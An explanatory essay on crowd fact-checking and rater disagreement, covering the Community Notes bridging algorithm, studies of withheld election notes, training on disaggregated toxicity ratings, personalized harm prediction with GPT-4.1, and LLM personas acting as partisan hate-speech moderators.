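Community Notes originally used a supermajority rule, under which a fact-check qualified if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful." One party could therefore get its notes approved by supplying most of the raters. In February 2022, Twitter replaced the rule with a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, which predicts each rating like this:

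predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm is not given anyone's party. It searches for the leniency, helpfulness and viewpoint scores that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoint scores. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater's and note's viewpoint scores have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ.

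The algorithm then works in four steps:

1. It leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
2. It estimates the scores and gives each note a provisional status. A helpfulness score of at least 0.40 makes a note "helpful," and a score of −0.08 or less makes it "not helpful." Anything in between needs more ratings.
3. It removes raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of the clear verdicts, along with people who wrote too many poor notes.
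4. It estimates everything again from the remaining ratings.

Suppose the baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Ten people rate each of two notes:

| | Partisan note | Broadly liked note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the +1 side | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the −1 side | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Overall share | 90% | 80% |
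| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Under the 84% rule | Qualifies | Fails |
| Under the bridging algorithm | Fails | Qualifies |

The partisan note's approval is high because nine raters are on one side, and the algorithm attributes much of that approval to viewpoint. The real version also penalizes large scores, with a penalty five times as heavy for helpfulness scores as for viewpoint scores. It therefore explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before crediting the note itself.

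If Democrats have a viewpoint of +1, Republicans −1 and independents 0, the same formula gives the comment about Muslims a viewpoint of 0.2 and an offensiveness score of 0.3. These scores are the same for the lopsided pool and for equal thirds, so the method removes the effect of the pool's composition in this example. But 0.3 is below the threshold, so the comment gets no label.

Twitter's team tested the algorithm in survey experiments. In the December 2021 wave, people who saw notes it had selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes selected by supermajority. The 41% figure may be too high, because the team used this wave to choose among algorithms. In the next wave, which included notes that scored too low for public display, the reduction was 26%. The algorithm's notes seemed more helpful to both parties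 than notes selected by the other methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the switch. Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores, but the difference was not statistically significant in a sample of 160. Other things changed on the platform during those months, so the algorithm may not have caused all of these results. Bertani and colleagues also warn that the viewpoint score does not directly measure political ideology. It comes close in the United States, where Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design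 creating risks in electoral processes*, found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative viewpoint score and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one.

### True corrections that nobody sees

Even if the partisan note in the example is true, the algorithm will withhold it if the −1 side rejects it for embarrassing their candidate. The formula has no term for accuracy, so it treats a true but divisive note the same as a false one that appeals to one side.

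Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 11.97% of notes calling a post misleading reached "helpful" status. Around the 2024 US presidential election, the share was 6.9% for notes about the election and 14.7% for all notes from the same weeks. It was 39% for notes about scams and impersonation, which rarely divide people by party. Election notes also reached that status less often than average in Britain, France and Germany. Some election notes may have been poor, so these rates don't show how many good corrections the algorithm withheld.

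*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, which found that X never displayed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election. The paper also describes simulations in which a small fraction of biased raters could keep helpful notes from appearing, so a minority that always votes against the other side's notes can gain something like a veto.

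Agreement also takes time. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) found in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* that the first helpful note appeared a mean of 65.7 hours and a median of 15.3 hours after the post.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the Community Notes algorithm gives all raters equal influence once it has adjusted for their viewpoints. They propose an alternative that takes rater quality into account. This could help if careful raters are outnumbered, but it requires a measure of quality that doesn't just reward agreement with the majority.

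Other platforms are adopting similar systems. According to *Community Notes*, Meta's page explaining its program, people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* that YouTube and TikTok are also testing notes. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues stress that X's system infers contributors' differences entirely from how they rate and uses no explicit traits, so it is not a party quota. These rules apply to notes on posts, and it remains unclear whether AI companies politically balance the raters who label their safety data.

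### Keeping the disagreement

A team can also report each group's percentage instead of a single label, for example that 70% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 30% of Republicans found a comment offensive. This distinguishes the comment from one that offends half of every group, which would get the same overall figure. The main drawback is that it requires far more raters. Estimating each group's percentage to within about 10 points takes roughly 80 to 100 people per group, whereas many datasets use three to five people per item in total. If a filter has to block or allow the comment, someone still has to choose a cutoff.

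Ali and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep raters' disagreements in the training data. They trained seven language models on toxicity ratings combined in different ways. Using every individual rating reduced the toxicity of the models' answers about 53% more than using the majority label. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well, so the benefit didn't come only from having more training examples.

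Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed worked worst, reducing toxicity about a sixth as much as using every rating did. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so this rule discarded most of the data. A team that required agreement across parties could have the same problem, because its classifier would learn little from the items that divide people. But Ali's team measured toxicity with another language model, so the results don't show that liberals and conservatives would find the trained models fairer.

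Another option is to train a separate model for each political group. When Ali and colleagues did this with ratings of emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. The choice of group made no significant difference to toxicity. Separate models preserve each group's average view but not the disagreement within it, which was considerable in this study. Someone must also decide who gets which model. A user could choose one for a private chatbot, but a platform deciding whether to delete a public post needs one answer for everybody.

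Predicting each person's ratings avoids treating a party as if its members agreed. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of 50 others. These are the average errors on the 100-point harm scale:

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 points |
| Average ratings from all raters | 25.4 points |
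| A written profile of the person's values, based on their ratings | 23.3 points |
| The person's own ratings | 19.6 points |

Average ratings hardly reduced the prediction error, while a person's own ratings reduced it by about a quarter. The written profile helped less than the person's own ratings, so a summary of someone's values seems to lose useful detail. A label such as "conservative" contains even less detail. Some of the improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale, since someone who rates everything high is easy to predict even if their values are unknown.

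Personalization is hard to put into practice because few users will rate 100 prompts before using a chatbot. It also raises a safety problem. Someone who sees little harm in instructions for poisoning a neighbor would get a more permissive assistant, though the neighbor has as much at stake as the user. A company would need limits that no user's ratings could change, and would have to decide whose judgments to base them on.

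### Language models as simulated partisans

Asking a language model to answer as a liberal and then as a conservative would be much cheaper than recruiting raters from both groups. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested how such personas label hateful content. They started with 200,000 computer-generated descriptions of people, had six open models answer a political questionnaire in character, and selected 400 personas with extreme results for each model.

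Personas barely changed the models' overall accuracy but did change which posts the models flagged. The clearest test used 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all labeled hateful in the original dataset. The table shows the percentage of these posts that left-wing and right-wing personas flagged, followed by the odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means left-wing personas had higher odds of flagging a post.

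| Target | Llama-3.1-8B: left, right (ratio) | Qwen2.5-32B: left, right (ratio) | Llama-3.1-70B: left, right (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66%, 48% (2.14) | 54%, 37% (1.98) | 70%, 51% (2.19) |
| Communists | 65%, 43% (2.47) | 51%, 39% (1.63) | 69%, 55% (1.78) |
| Democrats | 55%, 42% (1.71) | 50%, 44% (1.24) | 65%, 49% (1.93) |
| Left-wingers | 61%, 42% (2.12) | 48%, 35% (1.74) | 61%, 41% (2.23) |
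| Right-wingers | 57%, 43% (1.76) | 44%, 50% (0.78) | 63%, 76% (0.54) |
| Republicans | 51%, 41% (1.54) | 45%, 51% (0.78) | 56%, 68% (0.59) |
| Conservatives | 56%, 42% (1.77) | 43%, 51% (0.74) | 54%, 62% (0.73) |
| All posts | 60%, 43% (2.02) | 49%, 40% (1.45) | 63%, 51% (1.65) |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more posts whichever side the posts attacked. In the two larger models, personas were more sensitive to hate aimed at their own side, but left-wing personas still flagged more posts overall, probably because most of the posts attacked the left.

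Simulated partisans may not match human ones, and Civelli and colleagues didn't compare the two. The personas were extreme by design, while many real raters have mixed or moderate views. A model may also exaggerate what each side objects to, as people often do when they guess how the other party will react. The personas may also understate ordinary disagreement. On general hate speech, personas from different political quadrants agreed with an average kappa of 0.83 to 0.84 in the three text models. Human raters typically reach only moderate agreement, though they were rating different material.

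The models also produce different partisan patterns. The smallest model's pattern resembles the preference gap between Democrats and Republicans over removing false headlines, while the other two show something closer to favoritism on both sides. A team using only simulated raters could not tell which pattern was realistic. It could find out by having Democrats and Republicans label the same 688 posts, but it would need to repeat the comparison whenever it changed models.
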